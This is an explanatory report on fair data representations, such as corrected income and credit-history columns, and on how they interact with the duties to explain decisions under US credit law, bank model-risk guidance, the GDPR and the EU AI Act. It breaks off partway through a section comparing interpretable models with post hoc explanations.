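# Interpretability requirements in regulated decisions, and fair data representations that keep their meaning

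## Fair representations, protected characteristics and explanations: the basic ideas

A fair representation is a transformed version of a dataset, designed to carry little information about a protected characteristic while staying useful for prediction. A protected characteristic is an attribute such as sex, race or age on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. Computer scientists have worked on learning such representations since about 2013, usually for use in lending, insurance, hiring and medicine. Organisations in those fields often have to explain their decisions as well. An explanation normally refers to the data behind the decision, so transforming the data also changes what has to be explained.

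### One loan application

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. Her raw file doesn't record her sex. The bank has noticed that income and length of credit history differ between its male and female customers, so it transforms every file before scoring it.

| Entry | Raw file | Transformed file | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,100 | $3,350 | +$250 |
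| Length of credit history | 4 years | 5.5 years | +1.5 years |
| Missed payments, last two years | 2 | 2 | 0 |

"Monthly income" in the transformed file is a corrected column, meaning that it keeps the original column's name and units but holds changed values. The correction is the corrected value minus the original value, for one person and one column. A scoring model uses the transformed file to give the applicant 58 points. The cut-off is 60, so the bank declines her and sends a letter giving two missed payments and a short credit history as its reasons. In the United States, such a letter is called an adverse action notice, and it must state the creditor's specific principal reasons for turning down an applicant.

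The applicant sees only the letter and can check it only against what she knows about herself. The credit officer who takes her call when she complains can see the raw file, the score and the decision. An internal validator, who works for the bank but did not build the model, reviews the transformation and the scoring model column by column before launch. An outside auditor, perhaps a government examiner, may review every stage from raw file to letter across thousands of applicants, often long after the decisions were made.

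In US lending these checks are routine. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit dedicated to complying with it. One specialist said that most firms start by reviewing a model's inputs by hand, asking whether each has an intuitive relation to creditworthiness. Statistical tests for inputs that track a protected characteristic supplement this review. The manual review only works if the reviewer knows what each input means.

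### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

A score can still depend on a person's sex after sex is removed from the data, because other inputs can reveal it. A permitted input that reveals a protected characteristic is called a proxy. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, point to the relationship column in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records often used to test fairness methods. The entry "wife" in that column directly reveals the person's sex. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a lending system that has no data on skin colour but learns that people from one postal code tend to default, and predicts accordingly. Redlining likewise uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class.

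Some features act as proxies only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, whereas a browsing history does so through many small signs together. A bank that screens its columns one at a time could pass all of them and still have a model that can infer a person's sex.

Averages can also mislead. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, imagines a yes-or-no column that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. The column's overall correlation with membership may be weak, yet every "yes" identifies a member. Sharma therefore judges a column by its most revealing value or range of values, and adjusts the threshold for the size of the group. For a group that makes up half the applicants, evidence of 19 to 1 raises the probability of membership to 95%.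 For a group that makes up 3%, it takes about 614 to 1. A bank that flagged columns only at 95% would overlook strong proxies for small minorities.

Deleting the proxies as well would often discard legitimate, useful information. In Sharma's example, length of credit history helps to predict repayment but also indicates age. Transforming the column is an attempt to keep the information about repayment while removing the information about age.

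### Two measures of fairness

The bank needs a measure to know whether a transformation has helped. Suppose it scores 100 men and 100 women, and someone knows which of them would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would default, and approved | 2 | 3 |
| All approved | 50 | 35 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

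P(approved | man) = P(approved | woman)

The bank fails this test, at 50% against 35%. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups among people who merit one:

P(approved | man, would repay) = P(approved | woman, would repay)

The bank passes here, since 48 out of 60 and 32 out of 40 are both 80%. That percentage is the true positive rate, and the gap in equality of opportunity is the difference in this rate between the two groups.

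Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second measure because they thought the first, demographic parity, was seriously flawed. Demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully among men and carelessly among women, provided the approval rates match. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever repayment rates differ between the groups. In the table, a bank with perfect foresight would approve 60 men and 40 women, and would fail the parity test. To reach parity by approving more women, the actual bank would have to approve 15 more. Only 8 of the women it declined would repay, so at least 7 of the new loans would go bad.

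Equality of opportunity also has a weakness, because it relies on the "would repay" row and a bank does not normally find out whether the people it declined would have repaid. In other settings the record of merit may be biased, for example if it consists of past managers' ratings. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, note that measures that ignore such records, such as demographic parity, may then be more suitable. Repayment is a more objective record than a manager's rating, so equality of opportunity is better suited to credit than to hiring.

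In law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule produces unjustified unequal outcomes between groups without mentioning the characteristic. A score that relies on the entry "wife" may be disparate treatment. The 15-point gap in approvals may be disparate impact, but we cannot tell from the counts alone whether the bank has a justification.

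### What makes a representation fair

Let x be one person's raw file, s that person's protected characteristic and y the outcome the bank wants to predict. A transformation T turns x into T(x), and a predictor f takes T(x) and returns the score or decision, f(T(x)). *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) gives the strict definition: a representation is fair if it is statistically independent of the protected characteristic. For any set A of possible transformed files,

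P(T(x) in A | man) = P(T(x) in A | woman)

The equation implies demographic parity. If A is the set of transformed files that the bank's predictor f approves, the equation means that men and women have equal approval rates. This holds for any f that uses only T(x). For equality of opportunity, Quadrianto and colleagues require independence only among people with the favourable outcome, here those who would repay.

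Independence alone is easy to achieve, because a transformation that gives everyone the same file satisfies the definition perfectly. Such a file is worthless, so the transformation must also preserve useful information. In *Learning Fair Representations*, the work that started the field, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) aimed to lose any information that identifies members of the protected group "while retaining as much other information as possible". Their training objective has three parts: the two groups should look alike after transformation, the original data should remain recoverable, and predictions should be accurate.

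Much later work has kept the first and third parts and dropped the middle one. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, state the problem in a common modern form:

minimise I(T(x); s), subject to I(T(x); y) ≥ α

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. α is the amount of information about the outcome that the representation must keep. The formula does not reward keeping income recognisable as income. For example, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that if only one prediction task counts, a single yes-or-no value equal to the final prediction does as well as any richer representation.

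Real transformations reach independence only approximately. Leakage is the information about the protected characteristic that someone can still recover from a fair representation.

### Cleaning the data once for many users

If the guarantee holds for every predictor, one party can transform the data and many others can use it. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that builds the transformation and vendors who then build any classifiers they like using the transformed data. McNamara and colleagues divide the work among three roles. A data producer prepares the transformed data, a data user makes decisions from them, and a data regulator oversees fair use. In their lending example, these are a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority. One company can also fill all three roles, with management setting the fairness criterion, one team transforming the data and the other teams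 using the result.

Pouget and colleagues stress that, with this division, nobody has to audit each team's model separately. McNamara and colleagues are more concerned with incentives. A bank that profits from accurate scores has little reason to look hard for leakage, and might prefer a weak test that makes the data look free of it. A separate producer can give the regulator a mathematical upper limit on the approval gap that any user of the data could cause. The producer needs the protected characteristic, or an estimate of it, to build T. US lenders rarely observe it and usually infer it, often from surnames and addresses.

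A representation that is fair for one task may not be fair for another. In an early test on the Adult data, Zemel and colleagues built a representation with sex as the protected characteristic and income as the prediction task, then reused it to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between the sexes in the predictions fell by more than 97%, but the test covered only one dataset and one second task. Pouget and colleagues later ran five newer methods on two datasets with four new tasks each. The methods did reasonably well on tasks close to the one used in training, but worse on loosely related or unrelated tasks. With hospital records, some predictors built on supposedly fair data produced larger gaps between age groups than predictors built on the raw data. This would have been impossible if the representations had been exactly independent of age, so they must still have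 contained information about it. A bank that has checked a transformation for loan approval therefore needs to check it again before using it for credit limits or fraud detection.

### Hidden codes and corrected columns

The definition of T does not specify the form of T(x). It can be a hidden code, also called a latent representation, whose learned dimensions have no names in the original data. An early method, by Zemel and colleagues, learns a set of prototypes, which are typical points among the customers, and replaces each person's file with the probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The loan applicant would become something like 0.61, 0.22, 0.17. These numbers may predict repayment well, but the credit officer cannot find the applicant's income among them.

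The alternative is to keep T(x) in the same space as x, so that a file with columns for income and credit history comes out with the same columns. Quadrianto and colleagues explicitly require this so that the representation has the same meaning as the input. McNamara and colleagues likewise assume that data in the original format can still be interpreted using existing knowledge of the field.

A column of data can keep its name and units after a fairness correction but no longer mean what it did. In *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) trained several models that add a learned correction to each original value, and then inspected the corrections. In COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, they expected a fair correction to narrow the gap between black and white defendants in the average number of prior crimes.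 One model widened the gap, yet its decisions were still fair overall. A reader who took the new numbers for a fairer count of prior crimes would have been wrong. The corrected column lacked preserved semantics, the property that a person who knows the original column can read the corrected one correctly.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The predictor f is interpretable if a person can follow its own structure from inputs to output, as with a short scorecard. A small decision tree can also qualify, because each branching point applies a stated test to one input. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, for instance by varying each input and recording how far the score moves. A scorecard shows the reader the rule that made the decision, while a post hoc explanation only describes that rule and can be inaccurate.

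Either way, the explanation describes f, and f takes T(x) as its input. A ten-line scorecard built on a hidden code is easy to follow, and it could show the applicant that dimension 7 lowered her score by twelve points. An interpretable predictor therefore helps her only if she also understands what its inputs mean.

Fair representations are in tension with explanation because applicants, credit officers, validators and auditors all reason with familiar quantities such as income and years of credit, and the transformation has to change these quantities where they differ between groups. In the invented file above, it changed income and credit history but left missed payments as they were. The bank's letter gives a short credit history as the reason for its decision. If the bank states that history as four years, it cites a figure that the scoring model never used, but if it states five and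 a half, the applicant can correctly reply that she has had credit for four.

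## Finding out what the law requires to be explained, and to whom

US credit law lets the bank in the car loan example give "length of credit history" as a reason in its letter without printing either the raw or the corrected figure. A European lender would also have to tell the applicant, if she asked, which of her personal data it had used and how. The bank's own validators need to understand the whole model.

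A transformation can therefore meet one reader's needs but not another's. Anyone building such a system should find out early who can demand an explanation, what it must cover and when it must be given.

### US credit: the reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US federal law against discrimination in lending. It entitles every applicant who suffers adverse action to a statement of the creditor's reasons (GovInfo). Adverse action includes refusing credit, withdrawing it, or worsening the terms of an existing account. The statement must give the specific reasons for the action (OpenJurist).

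The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It also has 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant does not take up. The written notice can either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the creditor has 30 days to reply. A bank that gives reasons only on request may therefore have to produce them 120 days after receiving the completed application. By then it may have retrained the transformation, so it needs to keep the raw file, the corrected file and the version of the transformation that turned one into the other.

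Business borrowers have somewhat weaker rights to an explanation. A creditor can give notice orally to a firm with revenues of $1 million or less. A larger firm gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. Creditors that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all notices orally, including the reasons.

Most of the detail on what counts as a reason is in the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor must give a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. If the creditor denied her a loan because of the age of her car, the notice must include that reason. Under Regulation B itself, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the creditor's internal policies or failed to reach the qualifying score.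 The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

An adverse action notice still explains little. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The creditor also does not have to disclose the model, the weights or the value it scored.

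When a model and a person share the decision, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring stage and a credit officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a grey band and her application went to an officer, the notice must draw on both stages. The officer may then have looked at four years of credit history while the model scored five and a half, so one phrase in the notice would refer to two different numbers.

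Regulation B contains no rule on corrected columns, so whether a bank can cite one as a reason for denial depends largely on what "accurately describe" means. Suppose the bank's scorecard gives one point for each year of corrected credit history. The applicant scored 58 with a corrected history of 5.5 years. With her raw four years and all else equal, she would have scored 56.5. Her history was short by either measure, so naming it is fair. Another applicant has six years of credit history, which the bank corrects down to four and a half. He scores 59, one point below the cut-off, but would have passed with 60.5 on his raw history.

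"Length of credit history" names the column that cost him the loan, but the correction made the difference. The bank's lawyer could answer that the column was the factor scored, and that the bank need not explain how a factor counted. The applicant could reply that the label describes a quantity the bank did not use. His argument seems the stronger one, since anyone who reads the label will take it to mean his actual history. (Whether the bank may lower his figure because of his sex at all is a separate legal question.)

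A hidden code contains no factor that a creditor could name in a notice. The creditor would have to trace the score back through the code to the original entries and report those, relying on a post hoc explanation being right.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information that comes from outside the creditor. The Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists three cases in which the law requires a notice: the creditor acted on a consumer report, on information from certain other third parties, or on information from a corporate affiliate. If the creditor used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five when the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so under the CFPB commentary they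 cannot replace the reasons ECOA requires. A lender that declines someone over unpaid debts must cite the unpaid debts, not just disclose that it consulted a credit report.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

Compliance manuals often cite two CFPB circulars that are no longer in effect. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that creditors must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Circular 2023-03 covered the CFPB's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. A creditor could not tick the nearest item if it did not match the real reason. The creditor might also need to be more precise than a label such as "purchasing history" if it had cut someone's credit limit because of particular kinds of spending.

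The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the CFPB's notice that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the agency intended to keep reviewing which documents to retain.

Despite the withdrawal, the act still entitles each applicant to reasons, and neither the act nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models. Appendix C of Regulation B, which contains the sample forms and the official comments on them, also supports the point about checklists (CustomsMobile reproduces the appendix in a version checked in August 2026). If the listed reasons are not the factors a creditor used, checking the closest one does not satisfy the notice requirement. For example, a creditor that considers only bank references must write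 "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Creditors and applicants no longer have the CFPB's published view of how much detail is enough when a model uses unusual data, so a lender has more room to argue that a broad label will do. The same gap affects corrected columns, where the dispute is also about how closely a label must match what the model scored. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026 but left the notice duties in place.

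### US banks: explaining the model to those who review it

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance for the people who build, use and check a bank's models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same new guidance and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

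The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is much weaker than a legal duty. Under its terms, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. According to a footnote, they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. They excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but the guidance still covers conventional credit scores, including those that use machine learning. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

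The passage on conceptual soundness comes closest to requiring interpretability. To check that a model is sound, validators assess and document its design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and selection of data, and examine how the developers built and tested it. Evaluating the underlying theory makes sense for some models, but the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore use an interpretable model or defend an opaque one with other evidence.

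Transforming the data adds choices that a validator would have to assess. In the running example, a validator would want to know why the bank corrected some columns and not others, how it determined each customer's sex, and why the correction was $250 for this applicant. If the developers can answer the last question only by pointing to a trained network, the validator has to rely on tests of the network's behaviour.

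The regulators wrote only two sentences on documentation. They note that adequate documentation supports good risk management, for example by helping to keep operations running and to track recommendations and exceptions. SR 11-7 had set a clearer standard, under which people unfamiliar with a model should be able to learn from the documents how it operated, what its limits were and which assumptions it relied on. That older standard still makes sense for corrected columns, because a new validator will assume that a column called "monthly income" holds monthly income unless they read otherwise in the documentation.

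The transformation may itself be a model under the guidance, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic. A neural network that produces corrected incomes almost certainly qualifies. It is safer to treat adding $250 to every woman's income as a model too if the bank derived the $250 from a statistical theory of group differences, even though the adjustment may look like simple arithmetic.

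The regulators also advise banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. Sharing one transformation across many teams creates this risk. If the transformation overcorrects credit history, every score built on it contains the resulting error. When an outside company supplies the transformed data, the bank may never receive the code or the original data. It should still understand the vendor's design, development data and performance, and keep monitoring the results.

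### The GDPR: which data the decision used, and how

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every industry. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) sets out the relevant articles in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from someone must tell her if it will make automated decisions about her. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 14 extends this duty to data from other sources, such as a credit bureau. Both articles usually take effect before there is a decision to explain, so they require a general account of the system. Article 15 lets her request the information later, together with a copy of her data. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

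Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation. That right appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it existed.

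Lenders could also argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because an employee took the final decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved, made that argument harder. SCHUFA, which did not itself lend money, had calculated a score for the probability that a person would meet payment commitments, and a lender had used the score in refusing a loan. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the decision, and the lender would have to explain it without having the necessary information. According to the law firm Bristows' commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

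The SCHUFA ruling is relevant when a credit bureau transforms the data and banks build models on the result. The court considered a finished probability, whereas a bureau that sells corrected columns supplies inputs. But some fair representations are so compressed that they amount to a score. A bureau that sells one may itself be making the decision, and may owe the explanation.

The Austrian case settled what "meaningful information" must contain, a question SCHUFA had left open, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. In 2019 an Austrian court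 found this inadequate. Another court then had to work out what the company should disclose, and appointed an expert.

The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

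The CJEU took a different approach in a February 2025 ruling, which its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

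This ruling is much more demanding than Regulation B for transformed data. The car loan applicant would be entitled to know that the lender had changed her income and credit history before scoring them. If the size of the change depended on her sex, the lender also used her sex, or its estimate of it, as personal data. A lender that describes only the scorecard has left out part of the procedure it applied.

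To be useful to her, an explanation of what would have changed the result must also use figures she can check. At one point per corrected year, she needed 7.5 years of corrected credit history to reach 60 points, but she can't know her corrected history. If the correction stays at 1.5 years, that threshold equals six years of actual credit history. A lender can give her this figure only if it can convert corrected values back into real ones. With a hidden code, it would have to search for changes to the raw file that reverse the decision.

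She may see the corrected values anyway, because they are information about her and a request for a copy of her data probably covers them. She would then find a monthly income of $3,350, which she has never earned, and might ask the lender to rectify it, as the GDPR allows for inaccurate data. Recording the correction in a separate, clearly labelled entry would help to avoid that dispute.

### The AI Act: duties to users now, and to affected people later

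The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives employment and access to essential services as examples. Credit scoring of individuals falls under essential services. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them.

Article 13 requires the developer, which the act calls the provider, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. In the running example, the overseer is the credit officer. An officer who sees only the corrected columns could not tell whether an odd score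 came from the customer's circumstances or from the transformation, so meaningful oversight probably requires both the original and the corrected values.

The European Union's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and has no stated deadline. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provider's instructions under Article 13 must give the deployer what it needs to answer, but the provider does not answer affected people itself.

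Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Austrian ruling, someone refused credit by a fully automated system would therefore normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a person makes the decision with a system's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such cases.

All these duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then postponed sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. In the recitals, the European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86,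 so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 seems to do very little in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before Chapter III's starting date, the act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit scoring system in use today predates that date. On the most natural reading, a private lender therefore owes no Article 86 explanation before 2 December 2027, and after that only for systems that are new or significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

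The opposing argument is that legislators left Article 86 at its original date, and that choice would have almost no effect if nobody could use the right for another sixteen months. A court might accept this argument despite the wording of Article 111(2). A lender whose system can already produce GDPR explanations runs little risk either way, because the same records would support an Article 86 explanation.

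The 2026 regulation also added Article 4a, which covers permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The article already applies, but it doesn't cover what a lender must explain.

### Insurance, hiring and medical software

ECOA largely doesn't cover insurers, but the FCRA does. A US insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the customer, identify the agency that supplied the report and explain how to dispute it. This gives the customer access to the data but not to the insurer's reasons. Many states also require insurers that use credit information to give up to four main reasons for the decision, and "poor credit history" is too general to count. In the EU, the GDPR applies to all personal insurance, but Annex III of the AI Act includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A car insurer that corrects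 its customers' data would therefore be covered by the GDPR but not by Annex III.

US federal law generally doesn't require employers to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected. If an employer uses a background report from an outside company, the FCRA requires the employer to give the candidate a copy before acting on it, so that she can point out mistakes. In 2024, the CFPB's Circular 2024-06 applied these duties to algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025. Whether a score counts as a consumer report now depends on the FCRA's definition. European candidates have stronger rights. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, and the AI Act includes employment in its list of uses. A European employer that rejects candidates automatically must therefore already explain how it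 used their data.

The main US test for medical software is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. By statute, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it passes this test and meets other conditions, such as not analysing medical images or signals. It then escapes review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that fails the test is not illegal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. A recommendation based on a hidden code would probably fail. One based on a corrected laboratory value might also fail, unless the clinician can see the original measurement and the reason for the change. In the EU, Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that AI in medical devices remains subject to the high-risk rules, with a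 deadline of 2 August 2028. Patients gain little from Article 86, since most medical devices are not among the uses in Annex III.

The duties below are those in force, or due to come into force, as of December 2026.

| Setting and rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit: ECOA and Regulation B | Applicant | Specific principal reasons, naming the factors actually scored | Within 30 days of a completed application, or within 30 days of a request for reasons | Binding |
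| US credit: FCRA | Applicant | Use of outside information; any credit score used and its key factors | With or after the adverse decision | Binding |
| US bank models: SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Validators, model users, auditors, examiners | Design, assumptions, data, testing and limits of the model | Usually before first use, then through monitoring | Not enforceable; mainly for banks above $30 billion |
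| EU, all sectors: GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Person whose data the organisation holds | Existence, logic and likely consequences of automated decisions | At collection, or normally within a month for data from elsewhere | Binding |
| EU, all sectors: GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Person subject to an automated decision | Which personal data the organisation used, how, and the procedure it actually applied | Normally within a month of a request | Binding |
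| EU high-risk systems: AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and its overseers | How to interpret, oversee and override the system | Before and during use | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; from 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU Annex III uses: AI Act Article 86 | Person affected | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | On request; no stated deadline | Formally since 2 August 2026; probably little effect before 2 December 2027 |
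| US insurance: FCRA and state laws | Customer | Use of a consumer report; in many states, up to four main reasons | With or after the adverse decision | Binding; details vary by state |
| US hiring: FCRA | Candidate | Copy of the background report, but no reasons for the decision | Before the employer acts on the report | Binding |
| US medical software: FDA test | Clinician | Basis of each recommendation, in a form she can review independently | When she uses the recommendation | A condition for avoiding regulation as a device |

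## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explanation added afterwards

The bank in the car loan example must give accurate reasons for its refusal, but no rule in the table above specifies what kind of model it must use. *AI FAQS*, by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies technology in finance, notes that the law generally sets no threshold for how transparent a model must be. The bank could score applicants with an interpretable model and read the reasons directly from it, or use a more complex model and add a post hoc explanation.

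### Why many regulated users choose interpretable models

Interpretable models make mistakes easier to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2015 model of pneumonia deaths, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma patients in the data did well because doctors had treated them aggressively. The model added up a separate contribution from each input, so a doctor could see the asthma rule and object to it. A black-box model would have applied the same rule without anyone noticing.

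Interpretable models also make decisions easier to contest. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, the proprietary risk score behind the dataset of US defendants mentioned earlier. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and typing errors in them have sometimes changed bail decisions. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A defendant can check for such errors more easily when a model has only five inputs. A judge who could read the model would also see that it does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and could consider that separately.

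A scorecard gives the same reasons every time for the same file. Some explanation tools rely on random sampling, so a second run can produce different reasons. This matters to a US lender that may have to supply its reasons months after the application. A scorecard is also simpler to validate, because the validator checks one model instead of a model and an explainer.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible. If a post hoc explanation matched a black box exactly, we could use the explanation as the model instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the explanation doesn't show which ones.

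An explanation can also predict a model's output well but misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model summarised a pattern in the scores but did not show how COMPAS produced them.

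The first argument is weaker against an adverse action notice than against a full account of a model. A notice only has to identify the main factors correctly, which it can do without reproducing the whole calculation. We can test whether explanation tools find the right factors.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She limits this claim to structured data "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", where she often finds no significant difference after careful preparation. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years if a person

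- is aged 18 to 20 and male,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. The first rule uses sex, which a US lender generally could not do, but anyone who reads the list can see this.

In a project on electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. However, interpretable models take effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and the ones designed to find very compact models took significantly longer to train.

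Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is. A bank can do this without waiting for a regulator.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Defenders of complex models reply that these models find patterns a scorecard misses. In lending, better predictions could mean more loans for people whom traditional scores assess inaccurately.

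Recent comparisons often use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which came from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a modern generalised additive model, meaning that it adds up separate contributions:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(credit history) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

A reviewer can plot each f as a curve. An EBM is harder to understand than a three-rule list, especially with hundreds of columns, but it shows exactly how much each term added to a score.

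The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). In lending, it is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

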